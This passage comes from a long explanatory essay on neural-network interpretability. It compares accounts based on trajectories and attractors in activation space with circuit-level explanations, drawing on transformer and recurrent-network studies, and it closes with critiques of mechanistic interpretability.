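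The shuffled control can't reveal this. If Fernando and Guitchounts moved each value together with its gradient, as their result of zero suggests, every order was as likely as its reverse. Reversing a path reverses its turns, so the turns would average zero for any data. A fairer control would shuffle the changes between layers, add them up again and recompute the gradients. A random walk would still make about 11 rotations under it, so only a clear difference from the shuffled version would be evidence of structure in Llama.

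In their most direct test of stability, Fernando and Guitchounts "teleported" the state. They laid a grid of points over the plane of the stream's two principal components and replaced the model's state with each point in turn, using a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The state tended to return towards its normal path after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far away after changes at layer 0 or 31. It thus recovered best in the middle layers, although the paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower ones. The poor result at layer 31 is weak evidence of instability, because almost no layers remained in which the state could recover.

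Teleporting a state erases the original sentence's information outside the plane, because it sets every other component to its average value. The sentences' paths through the plane were also similar to one another, so a return to the usual path doesn't show that the model has recovered what the sentence said. The state may only look normal for its depth. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleporting may be unrealistic and suggest swapping in activations from another input, as researchers do when testing circuits.

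### Curves that a projection creates

Random steps can also produce the curved paths in such plots. Researchers often plot a path along its first two principal components. For a long random walk in a space of very many dimensions, the first component contains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. Over time, the first traces half a cosine wave and the second a full one, so they form a smooth arc when plotted against each other. More generally, data that change smoothly, or contain the same pattern shifted in time, can have wave-like components even if nothing in them oscillates, as Maxwell Shinn describes in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023).

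One remedy is to measure the path in the full space and use projections only for illustration. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid did this for three small language models and 150 prompts in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026). They averaged the vectors at all positions and measured how sharply the path turned from layer to layer. The average turn was 41 to 48° for reasoning and analogy prompts and 15 to 18° for simple variations in wording. They suggest that curvature reflects how complex the computation is, but their groups of prompts also differed in ways other than difficulty.

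They also report that related prompts converge, which they consider consistent with attractors. Their index subtracts the average distance within a category from the average distance to other categories, so doubling the length of every vector doubles the index, although the prompts are no better separated relative to their spread. For example, distances of 2 and 3 become 4 and 6, and the index rises from 1 to 2. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the stream does grow with depth in Llama. Dividing by the overall scale would remove this effect, but to establish an attractor, researchers would still need to disturb the state and see whether it returns.

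Pandey and colleagues compared their results with untrained models and with shuffled layers. The untrained models are the more useful control, because shuffling would also destroy the smooth path of a random walk.

### Information in a state and information in use

A state can contain information that the network never uses. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the output is 3x. A probe can recover y perfectly, but changing y has no effect on the output. Decoding therefore shows that information is present in the state, but only an intervention can show that later layers respond to it.

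Representation engineering uses directions to read a model's state and change its behaviour. Andy Zou and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 for concepts such as honesty and harmfulness. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) presents it as an extension of mechanistic interpretability from discrete circuits to continuous activations. In a simple version, researchers subtract the model's average state on dishonest statements from its average state on honest ones to get a direction, v. They read a new state by taking its dot product with v, and change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of v to the state.

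This method treats the population as a whole, but it uses the state at a chosen layer and doesn't explain how the model reached that state. Adding v is a stronger test than reading it, but a model may respond to an artificial push along a direction it doesn't normally use, as the swapping experiments in GPT-2 showed.

### A shape predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted the shape of a cloud of states, which is harder than describing the cloud. They derived the shape from the training data before they looked for it in the network.

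They generated text with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state determines the probability of each token and of each next hidden state. In one simple example, the process endlessly repeats three steps. It produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out which step comes next. The observer's belief is a probability for each possibility, updated after every token by Bayes' rule:

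| Digits seen | Next is the 0 step | Next is the 1 step | Next is the random step | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and every new digit moves the observer to another point. The first and third rows give the same prediction for the next digit, but they are different beliefs. After "1, 0", one more digit always reveals the step, while an observer who has seen nothing yet can't be certain of it after one digit.

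A good predictor needs to distinguish such beliefs. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal within a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional final residual stream to the beliefs. The projected states reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and also appeared on inputs not used to fit the regression. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

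Another process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An optimal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. If the transformer represented only those probabilities, distances between its states should match distances between predictions. They matched distances between beliefs much better, with an R² of 0.95 compared with 0.31 for predictions. The beliefs appeared only when the states of all the layers were joined together, not in any single layer.

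This is much better evidence than a curved path in a projection, because the theory could have failed. A hand-built transformer also solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly, so a trained network did not have to represent them that way. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to update its predictions, and the processes they studied had at most five hidden states.

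Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, went on to explain how a one-layer transformer computes the beliefs for Mess3. Bayes' rule works through tokens in order, but attention processes them in parallel. The theory predicts that attention will instead add a separate correction for each token:

approximate belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given one token alone − starting belief)

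The theory predicts that a token's influence shrinks exponentially with distance, by a factor of 0.55 per position in one setting. The learned attention pattern matched this closely, and so did the vectors that the head copied. After attention, the states formed a different fractal, which the MLP layer then turned into the correct one. The theory predicts both the shape of the states and how the components produce it, so this is one of the clearest cases where explanations by states and by parts support each other.

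*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extends the idea and reports the predicted geometry in several kinds of network. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) addresses the problem that beliefs about a complicated world would need too many dimensions. If the world has five independent parts with three states each, a joint belief over all 243 combinations needs 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about the parts need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. The theory predicts that a network will place these separate beliefs at right angles.

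The evidence from ordinary language models is still limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma 2 9B for groups of learned features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. For five of the 13 candidate groups, position in the shape predicted the next token significantly better than the group's best single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. But even if random groups passed as often as the candidates, all three would fail 23% of the time, so the control is too small to show much.

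Levinson then pushed the state towards different corners of a shape to see whether the generated text changed accordingly. Only one of the five groups qualified for this test, because a judge model had to be able to match text to at least two of a group's corners. That group, which seems to track grammatical person, scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group, though the judge couldn't reliably recognise text from its third corner. Levinson treats the result as preliminary.

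### Counting along a curve

The best example from a large language model concerns the small task of predicting where each line ends in text with limited line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and decide whether the next word will fit.

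The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten learned features also describe the same representation, each active over a range of counts. One is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65, so their relative strengths show where the count lies between the two. The features correspond to points along the curve, which shows how they relate to one another.

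A linear probe alone would not have shown that the model stores the count along a curve. The probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but points spaced evenly around a half circle give almost the same figure, 0.986, when one uses their horizontal position to predict how far round they are. The probe succeeds because the curve runs roughly in one direction, although the model also uses its bends.

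The bends make it easy to compare the count with the line width. Suppose the model represents the count and the width as angles a and b on a circle. An attention head can rotate one of them by a small angle ε and take the dot product, which is cos(a − b + ε). This is greatest when the count is slightly below the width, so the head responds when the end of the line is near. If the model used a single number for each quantity, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the boundary.

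Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform such a rotation, with different offsets. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together the heads distinguish the whole range. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can largely separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

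The curve also has ripples. States for nearby counts are similar, states further apart point in somewhat opposite directions, and states even further apart are similar again. Such ripples appear whenever one packs many points into a few dimensions while trying to keep only neighbours close. They are a real property of the model's states, but researchers shouldn't look for a separate meaning in each one.

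Interventions show that Claude uses this representation. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for one count with the average for another, within those dimensions alone, changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into an ordinary sentence diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break, as expected if these heads track the count.

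For this task, the curve gives the simpler explanation. Gurnee and colleagues say that a list of features and their interactions imposes a "complexity tax", because it breaks one smooth operation into many small ones. But they found the curve through the features. They had little success when they first tried probing and patching, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They also relied entirely on features for the parts of the task that involve the meaning of words, where no one knows what the curve would be.

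T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models. It was clear in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, where probes for the count reached an R² of 0.79 to 0.87. In GPT-2, the best probe reached only 0.36, and models of that family predicted at most 20% of line breaks correctly. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted 64%, so size doesn't explain the difference. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18 across models, whereas Anthropic had found the count in the first two layers. These results support the geometry Anthropic reported, but T-Tech did not repeat the interventions.

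### Paths through a chain of reasoning

Several 2026 papers use trajectories to study reasoning, often to detect mistakes. Anderson followed Llama's final-layer state through more than 25,000 written chains of reasoning in law, science, code and mathematics. In every subject, and in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, successive movements had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation, in which reasoning zigzags through the space of states.

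A similarity of −0.4 is close to what unrelated states would produce. If each state were an independent random point, the similarity between two successive movements would be −0.5, because both movements include the state between them, with opposite signs. The value of −0.4 therefore suggests that successive states are only slightly related. This weak relation isn't surprising, because the final layer mainly prepares the next token, which can change completely from one step to the next.

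*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) tests an attractor claim by intervention. It starts from cases where the same prompt can lead to a correct or an invented answer, depending on a single randomly chosen token. Changing the state at layer 20 spoiled a correct answer in 58 to 67% of cases, while the reverse change repaired a wrong one in at most 29%. The paper interprets this as a wide, stable basin around invented answers. But a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones, which could make errors easier to cause than to correct. The wrong words also remain in the model's input at every later step, so they could sustain the error without any attractor in its internal state.

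*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) examined how a transformer's state moves through the layers. Ready-made measures of this movement did not work on every model and dataset, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise valid reasoning from the displacements between layers, h(l+1) − h(l). They hoped that subtraction would remove information that stays the same between layers, such as the wording of an answer, so that the classifier could not rely on it.

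Subtraction can also remove information that the classifier needs. A displacement of +2 might take a state from −1 to 1 and reverse the model's answer, or take it from 3 to 5 and change nothing. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found evidence of this loss on a set of school science questions. A linear probe on the state at one layer chose the correct answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the classifier that used displacements. The full state also contained more information about the answer's wording, and the probe's advantage largely disappeared on other benchmarks. Adding limited information about the state's position to the displacements improved accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks by up to 12% over displacements alone.

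The paper concludes that motion alone does not fully determine the computation. This is true of a single displacement. But a classifier given every displacement from the first layer onwards could add them up to recover each state minus the token's original embedding. Part of the gap may therefore come from what this classifier failed to learn rather than from information missing from the motion.

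A detector like this could warn a user that an answer is probably wrong. It would not explain the mistake, because the features it relies on may accompany bad reasoning without causing it. To test whether they help cause it, researchers would have to change the state along the path the detector identifies and see whether the model's answer changes.

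## Deriving the dynamics from the connections

Researchers usually find a network's attractors by running the network and searching its states. For some recurrent networks, they can instead calculate the attractors from the connections, linking the explanation by parts to the explanation by states. For the two-neuron networks, this took a line of algebra. For a large network, it is practical only if the connections have a simple structure.

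### From a million connections to one equation

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied such a structure in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. In its simplest form, the connection from neuron j to neuron i has strength mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of neurons. The number nⱼ sets how much neuron j adds to a signal that all the neurons share, and mᵢ sets how strongly neuron i responds to that signal. A table of connections with this form has rank one. For 1,000 neurons, the table has a million entries, but only 2,000 numbers determine them.

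Let xᵢ be the total input to neuron i, and φ(xᵢ) its activation. Here φ is tanh, an S-shaped function that has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With no outside input, the network follows

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + (mᵢ/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(xⱼ)

The sum is the same for every neuron, so the connections can push the state only along one direction, m, the list of all the mᵢ. Any part of the state that points another way gets no support and shrinks to less than 1% of its size within five units of time. What remains is xᵢ = κmᵢ, where κ is the state's position along m. Substituting this gives

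mᵢ dκ/dt = −κmᵢ + (mᵢ/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(mⱼκ)

and dividing by mᵢ leaves a single equation for the whole network:

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(mⱼκ)

The state κ = 0 is always a fixed point. Close to it, φ(mⱼκ) is almost equal to mⱼκ, so

dκ/dt ≈ (s − 1)κ, where s = (1/N) Σⱼ mⱼnⱼ

If the overlap s is below 1, small disturbances die out. If s is above 1, they grow, so zero is no longer stable. The growth stops because φ levels off, and κ settles at a positive value or its negative. For example, if every mⱼ is 1 and every nⱼ is 2, the equation is dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ, and the attractors are at about 1.92 and −1.92. The network can then store a choice between two options, and it loses that memory if its connections weaken until s falls to 1.

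Adding an outside input explains why single neurons can look confusing. If neuron i receives the input with weight Iᵢ, its total input settles at κmᵢ + Iᵢ, so each neuron mixes the shared signal and the outside one in its own proportions. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic simulated 3,500 neurons and switched on a constant input. Some neurons became more active, some became less active, and some did both in turn. Yet the average path of the state stayed in the plane spanned by m and I, as the theory predicts.

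Real brains are wired less regularly than this, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also added random connections. These spread activity into other directions and weakened the organisation along m. When the random part was much stronger than the structured part, κ fell to zero and the activity was chaotic. When the two were similar in strength, single neurons fluctuated chaotically while their average activity still lay along m.

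### One equation, many networks

Many sets of m and n give the same equation for κ. Suppose three networks of four neurons each have every mⱼ equal to 1. Their nⱼ differ but add up to 8 in each network, so all three follow dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. The table shows what happens to each network's memory if a researcher fixes one neuron's activation at zero.

| Values of n | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
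|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | weaker, attractors at ±1.29 | weaker, attractors at ±1.29 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | lost | unchanged |
| 5, −1, 3, 1 | lost | stronger, attractors at ±2.19 |

Nobody could tell these networks apart by recording them, because once the state lies along m, all four neurons have the same activation in every network. A neuron's activity depends on mᵢ and its effect on the others depends on nᵢ, so its tuning doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

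This is a milder problem than the rival circuits for one behaviour in GPT-2, which are incompatible accounts of a single network. Here, three different networks have the same dynamics. Although the connections determine the equation for κ, they can't be recovered from it. The equation is enough to predict how each intact network will behave, but predicting the effect of damage also requires n.

In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) describe the two kinds of explanation as two ways to read one table. Each row lists one neuron's input and output weights, and a researcher can check whether the rows fall into distinct groups. Each column is a direction in state space, such as m or n, and the angles between these directions shape the dynamics.

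### When distinct groups of neurons matter

The dynamics a network can produce depend on how many groups its neurons form. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) extends the derivation to connections of rank R, which are sums of R tables like the one above. Such a network has R variables like κ. If the network is large and its weights are drawn at random, its dynamics depend only on the statistics of the weights. With a single group of neurons, whose weights follow one bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the network has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. With enough groups, it can approximate any dynamics in R dimensions.

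A second group helps because neurons level off at different points. Let half of a rank-one network have m = 10 and n = −1, and the other half m = 1 and n = 6. Then

dκ/dt = −κ − ½ tanh(10κ) + 3 tanh κ

Near zero, the first half dominates and pulls the state back to zero. Further out, the first half's neurons level off, so the second half dominates and pushes the state outwards. This gives three attractors, at 0 and about ±2.46, so the network could hold "no decision yet" as well as either choice.

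In *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues asked which tasks need such groups. They trained networks of the lowest rank that could do a task and treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights. They then fitted one bell-shaped cloud to the points and drew the neurons of a new network from it. If the new network could do the task, the neurons needed no roles beyond what the cloud's overall shape provides. If it failed, they tried again with more clouds.

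| Task | Lowest rank | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the direction of moving dots | 1 | 1 |
| Combine evidence from two senses | 1 | 1 |
| Compare two stimuli separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Judge one of two features, depending on a cue | 1 | 2 |
| Judge one of n features, depending on a cue | 1 | n |
| Say whether two stimuli match | 2 | 2 |

One mixed population is enough for the first three tasks. The others require the network to change how it responds to the same input, which is hard for a rank-one network with a single group. In the theory, the effect of each input on κ is a fixed number multiplied by the group's average gain, which is how steeply its neurons respond. A cue that changes the gain scales the effects of motion and colour by the same factor, so it can't favour one over the other.

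A network with two groups of neurons can use a cue to change which input has more influence. Suppose group 1 passes on only motion and group 2 only colour. If the motion cue drives group 2 to the flat part of φ, where its gain is a tenth of group 1's, colour will have a tenth of the influence of motion. The colour cue does the reverse. Dubreuil and colleagues revealed groups of this kind by silencing chosen neurons, but the groups weren't always apparent from what the neurons responded to. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) reports a similar division in a network trained to reproduce activity in auditory cortex.

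The groups are not strictly necessary, because Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic had already designed a rank-two network that selects evidence by context using a single population. But in 2022 Dubreuil and colleagues reported that raising the rank did not remove the need for groups in the networks they had trained, because versions redrawn from one cloud still fell short of good accuracy. Training therefore seems to favour groups on this task.

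Even so, this answers the old dispute about single neurons more usefully than either side did. Whether sorting neurons into types helps depends on the task, and a researcher can test this by redrawing the network's connections.

### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

All of this work starts from networks that researchers built or trained to have low rank. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, start from an ordinary trained network and look for a small circuit hidden in it. Their large network had 50 neurons, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, and did the motion-or-colour task from the 2013 monkey study. The small circuit had eight nodes: two for context, two for motion, two for colour and two for the choice. If y is the large network's activity, x is the small circuit's and u is the task input, then

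y ≈ Qx

dx/dt = −x + ReLU(wx + vu)

Each column of Q is a pattern of activity across the 50 neurons that represents one node. The matrix w holds the connections between nodes, and v holds the connections from the inputs. A fitting procedure adjusts Q, w and v until the small circuit reproduces both the large network's activity and its choices. The best fit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity on test data.

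In the fitted circuit, motion and colour nodes excite the corresponding choice nodes, and each context node inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant feature. In the motion context, for instance, the context node suppresses the colour nodes, so colour can't drive the choice.

A good fit to activity doesn't show that the large network works this way, so Langdon and Engel turned to its connections, W, which the fitting procedure had never used. If the small circuit is really there, then

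QᵀWQ ≈ w

The two sides had a correlation of 0.89. Researchers can use the same relation to alter one connection of the small circuit inside the large network. To change the connection from node B to node A by δ, they add δ × q_A(k) × q_B(l) to each weight from neuron l to neuron k, where q_A and q_B are the two nodes' patterns. With four neurons and the patterns (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), all 16 weights change by a quarter of δ, up or down, because the connection from B to A is spread across all of them.

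Langdon and Engel made two such changes. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes let colour influence choices about motion. Weakening the connection from "red" to "right" made the large network choose right less often when it was judging colour. Both results matched the small circuit's predictions. These are demanding tests because the researchers derived each change from a circuit fitted to activity, then applied it to weights that were not used in the fit.

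The result also bears on identifiability. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks and fitted 100 small circuits to each. For each network, the connections in the ten best fits had an average correlation of 0.98 with those in the best fit. Different networks varied more and fell into three clusters, but all of them suppressed the irrelevant feature. The agreement is partly due to the method, because the researchers fixed the number of nodes and what each one stood for. The fits show that one set of connections works best within that template, but a different template might fit equally well. Using separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons may also have made an inhibitory mechanism more likely.

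### Suppressed or merely ignored?

This mechanism seems to contradict the 2013 study, in which irrelevant motion still moved the state but the selection vector kept the motion from affecting the choice. Langdon and Engel found the same kind of selection vector in their networks, and they regard it as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. If they are right, the dynamical account and the circuit account describe the same mechanism.

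The network contained the irrelevant motion signal but didn't use it. When Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read motion from their network, it found a strong signal in both contexts. But pushing the state along the decoder's direction had little effect on choices, whereas an equally large push along the small circuit's motion direction shifted them.

The case is weaker for the monkeys. Langdon and Engel fitted the small circuit to the recordings from 2013 and found suppression there too. They found much less suppression with a version that had no connections between the nodes, as earlier analyses had. The suppression was also weaker on trials where the monkey made a mistake, as expected if failed suppression causes errors. But the circuit's directions accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7% in the other's, and nobody could alter the monkeys' connections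 to check.

### How far the derivation reaches

The derivation for κ assumes low rank, while in latent circuit inference low rank is a result of the fit. Langdon and Engel need the weaker condition that activity within the small circuit's directions stays there. Their relation between Q, W and w is exact only under further assumptions that trained networks meet approximately.

Even truly low-rank connections don't guarantee low-dimensional activity. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that the number of dimensions of activity in such a network equals the number of variables like κ plus the number of separate inputs. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) finds that noise arriving along many directions can also make the activity high-dimensional. A researcher who saw only the recordings might then miss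 that the connections are low-rank.

The tasks are also so small that researchers know the variables in advance, such as motion, colour, context and choice, and can give each a node. Nobody has such a list for a language model. A transformer's update changes from layer to layer, so one equation for κ could not describe it. The theory that Piotrowski and colleagues applied to a one-layer transformer covers both its components and its states, but it starts from the process that generated the training data rather than from the trained weights.

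The nearest equivalent for large models comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They predict the average path of each token through the layers. Let c(t) be the average vector of token t over all its appearances in a large body of text, and P(s, t) the average share of attention that a head gives to t when it is processing s. The head's average contribution to s is then approximately

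Σₜ P(s, t) × v(c(t))

where v is the function, fixed by the model's weights, that turns a vector into what the head copies from it. Adding up the heads and applying the MLP layer once to the result gives the averages for the next layer. The calculation starts from the embeddings and repeats this to the end, without ever correcting itself against the real model.

Adler and colleagues tested it on the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about two thirds of ordinary text. In GPT-2, the predicted and real averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last. The predictions were good through most of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 14B, but less so in two Llama models. Some similarity is inevitable, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. The method also beat a control that ran each token through the model by itself, by a margin that grew with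 depth, which is better evidence than the similarity alone. It also beat versions that gave tokens each other's attention patterns or replaced attention with counts of which words occur together.

This still falls short of the equation for κ. Adler and colleagues derive the path partly from the weights and partly from P, which they have to measure by running the model on text. Averaging over contexts also doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, and 1,000 paths through a space of thousands of dimensions are no easier to picture than the original states. Most importantly, an average path leaves out whatever depends on the particular sentence. The average vector for "John" is the same whether John is giving the drink or receiving it, and the indirect object circuit computes that difference.

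For three Pythia models early in training, Adler and colleagues could replace every attention head with its average without raising the loss. This stopped working at about the time the models learned to continue repeated sequences. In trained models, the heads that departed most from their averages included many that earlier researchers had linked to learning from the prompt. A prediction about whole states can therefore help locate the parts that a circuit explanation needs, even when a model is too large for anyone to derive its dynamics from the weights alone.

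## Is explanation by parts the right aim?

Some critics object to explanation by parts in principle, not only to the methods for producing it. They argue that a large network is too complex to explain this way, that researchers should instead explain how training produces networks, or that no efficient method can find the right parts. Philosophers also disagree about whether a description of a system's dynamics explains anything before someone connects it to the parts. Many interpretability researchers have given up on complete explanations and now judge their tools by how useful they are.

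### Too many parts for a short description

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte of weights briefly enough for a person to grasp. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of interacting parts.
2. A system like this usually has no short description at the level of its parts.
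3. People can only understand a short description.
4. Researchers should therefore look for explanations at a higher level.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that years of work on mechanisms have produced little practical value. They would rather start from a model's high-level representations, as representation engineering does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to question step 2. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities allow compression. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting position can replace a long table of its positions over time. But a compressed description can still be very long. A model that knows the capitals of 200 countries may look them all up in the same way, but a description of the lookup doesn't contain the 200 capitals.

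Another reply, suggested by recent evidence for readable neurons from Cammarata and from Tigges and colleagues, is that an explanation can be long if people need only a little of it at a time. At ten words per neuron, descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 4.6 million words, or nearly 50 books. Nobody would understand the model by reading them all, but people use longer encyclopedias by looking up a few entries. Looking up a few neurons works for a narrow question, such as why the model prefers "are" to "is". But an auditor who asks whether the model could ever help with a cyberattack doesn't know which neurons to look up, and the answer may depend on how hundreds of them combine.

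Step 4 doesn't necessarily follow either, because a higher-level description is not always shorter. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network had eight attractors. A network that stored 30 independent bits in the same way would have 2³⁰, or over a billion. It would be much simpler to describe the mechanism for one bit and add that the network has 30 of them. The reverse is true of a gas, since an engineer learns more from its temperature and pressure than from a list of its molecules' positions. We can't tell from the number of parts alone which of these a language model resembles.

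### Explaining how the network learned

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording wanted to change the question. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue, in outline:

1. To understand something, people need a compact statement of it.
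2. A network's architecture, objective and learning rule have a compact statement, but its trained weights do not.
3. Researchers should therefore try to understand how networks learn, not what the weights do after training.

They give neuroscientists similar advice, since the rules by which brains develop and learn may be simpler than the brains that result.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out a research programme along these lines, which they call learning mechanics. They start from four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. In its basic form, the learning rule is

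θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. Researchers know this equation exactly and can record every quantity in it. What makes learning hard to understand is the complexity of the interactions, so Simon and colleagues look for simplified cases they can solve, limits such as infinite width, and regularities that hold across many networks.

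A network with two weights shows what such a theory can explain. Its output is u × v × x, and its task is to return the input x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(1 − uv)². With very small steps, training follows

du/dt = v(1 − uv)

dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

If both weights start at 0.1, they stay equal, and their product p follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). The product takes 1.2 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 0.1, then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The theory explains why learning starts slowly and then speeds up, which nobody could tell from the final weights.

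It also explains which solution the network finds. Any two weights whose product is 1 solve the task, but training never changes u² − v². Starting weights of 0.1 and 0.1 therefore end at 1 and 1, while starting weights of 1.94 and 0 end at about 2 and 0.5. The two networks give identical answers, but raising v by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1x in the first and 0.2x in the second. When several circuits could explain a behaviour, knowing how the network learned might similarly help researchers work out which one it has.

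The difficulty with the argument is that what a network computes depends on its data as well as its learning rule. If the task were to return 5x, the same equations with a different target would make the product settle at 5. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 for each of its parameters, so the full recipe for the model, including the data, is much longer than the model itself. Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines are short because they leave out most of what makes one trained network different from another. Simon and colleagues include data among their ingredients but acknowledge that nobody has found a simple description of it.

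Learning mechanics also has a different purpose. Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict coarse statistics, such as how performance improves with a model's size. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case guarantees, whereas an auditor is usually looking for a rare exception. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They hope their theory will give interpretability firmer foundations, and don't present it as a replacement.

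### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how much computation a search for circuits requires in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). Their results support the following argument:

1. To explain a behaviour by parts, researchers must find the smallest circuit that produces it.
2. This problem is intractable in the worst case, and many variants of it are hard even to approximate.
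3. No efficient method can therefore guarantee an explanation by parts.

"Intractable" here means at least as hard as a large class of famous problems. A method that worked efficiently in every case could be used to solve all of those problems efficiently too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Suppose, for example, that a network's answer is right only if six conditions hold. Component A ensures conditions 1, 2 and 3, and B ensures 4, 5 and 6. C ensures 1 and 4, D ensures 2 and 5, and E ensures 3 and 6. A researcher who prunes A can then prune B as well, which leaves a circuit of C, D and E. This circuit looks minimal because it needs all three components, but A and B would have been enough by themselves. The researcher could find the smaller circuit by checking all 32 subsets of the five components, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets,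 which is too many to check.

The best reply is that an explanation rarely has to be the smallest possible. C, D and E are a good circuit if the network uses them, and a circuit with one unnecessary head is still informative. Adolfi and colleagues show that some modest goals are tractable, including finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and has at least one component it can't work without. To find one, a researcher can list the 144 heads in any order and remove them from the front. The full set works and the empty set fails, so at some point removing one more head must break the behaviour. Testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in at most eight tests. This guarantee is weak, because the circuit may still contain many useless heads.

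Worst-case results also don't establish how hard trained networks are to explain. Researchers routinely solve large instances of problems that are intractable in the worst case, because the instances that arise in practice have helpful structure. Trained networks may have such structure too, but nobody has proved it.

The hardness results matter most to someone who wants a guarantee that a circuit explanation holds for every input. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so no one can test a circuit on all of them. Explaining the network by its whole-state dynamics doesn't remove the problem, because a researcher would still need a guarantee that no untested input leads to an unknown attractor.

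### Do dynamical models explain?

Philosophers have debated this using an experiment in which people move two fingers from side to side. At low speed, people can keep the fingers in step or in opposition. As they speed up, moving in opposition becomes unstable and the fingers switch to moving in step. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described the switch with one equation:

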